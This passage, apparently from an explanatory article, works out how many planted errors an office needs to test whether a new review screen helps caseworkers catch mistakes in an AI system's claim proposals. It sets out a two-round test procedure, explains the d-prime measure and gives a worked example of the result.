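| Catch rate rises from 40% to | Planted errors needed in each round |
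|---|---|
| 50% | 388 |
| 60% | 97 |
| 70% | 42 |
| 80% | 23 |

The original audit used 30 errors, but two rounds of 30 would detect a rise to 60% only about a third of the time. Planting 97 errors among the 24,000 proposals the office handles in eight weeks would raise the error rate from 3% to about 3.4%, which caseworkers are unlikely to notice.

The office could run the test like this:

1. Before changing the screen, decide which types of error to test, how many false alarms are acceptable and what improvement would justify the change.
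2. Prepare 194 errors in pairs of similar type and difficulty, and randomly assign one from each pair to each round, so that nobody sees the same error twice.
3. Run the first round with the old screen. Don't tell caseworkers which errors they missed until both rounds are over, since feedback may have caused much of the improvement among Dissanayake's programmers.
4. Introduce the new screen, wait until people are used to it, and run the second round at the same workload.
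5. In both rounds, follow each rejection to the final decision and have experts recheck the real claims that caseworkers rejected.
6. Test again after six months, and after any major update to the AI system, because a new version may make different errors.

Using the same caseworkers in both rounds helps, because stable differences between them cancel out. But a before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the screen from the effects of practice, a change in the mix of claims or an update to the AI. Gan and Gan recommend introducing a tool to teams in random order, so that the teams still waiting serve as a comparison. This design needs more planted errors, roughly 190 per group in each round or about 750 in total, because the waiting teams' change has to be subtracted from the other teams' change. An office with six caseworkers probably can't manage that, so it should report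 an improvement after the change without claiming that the screen caused it.

To check that caseworkers haven't just become quicker to reject, the office can combine the two rates into a standard measure that Gan and Gan use:

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the standard bell curve. With a catch rate of 40% and a false alarm rate of 1%, d′ is about 2.1. With rates of 60% and 3.4%, it is still about 2.1, so the caseworkers would be no better at recognising errors. In a month with 12,000 proposals, they would stop about 72 more errors and hold up about 280 more correct claims. The office might accept that trade, but it could have achieved the same result without paying for a new screen by asking caseworkers to be stricter.

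Suppose caseworkers catch 39 of 97 errors before the change and 58 of 97 after it, with no increase in false alarms. The improvement is 20 percentage points, with a plausible range of 6 to 33. That would be a good reason to keep the new screen, but the office would still be well short of its 80% target.
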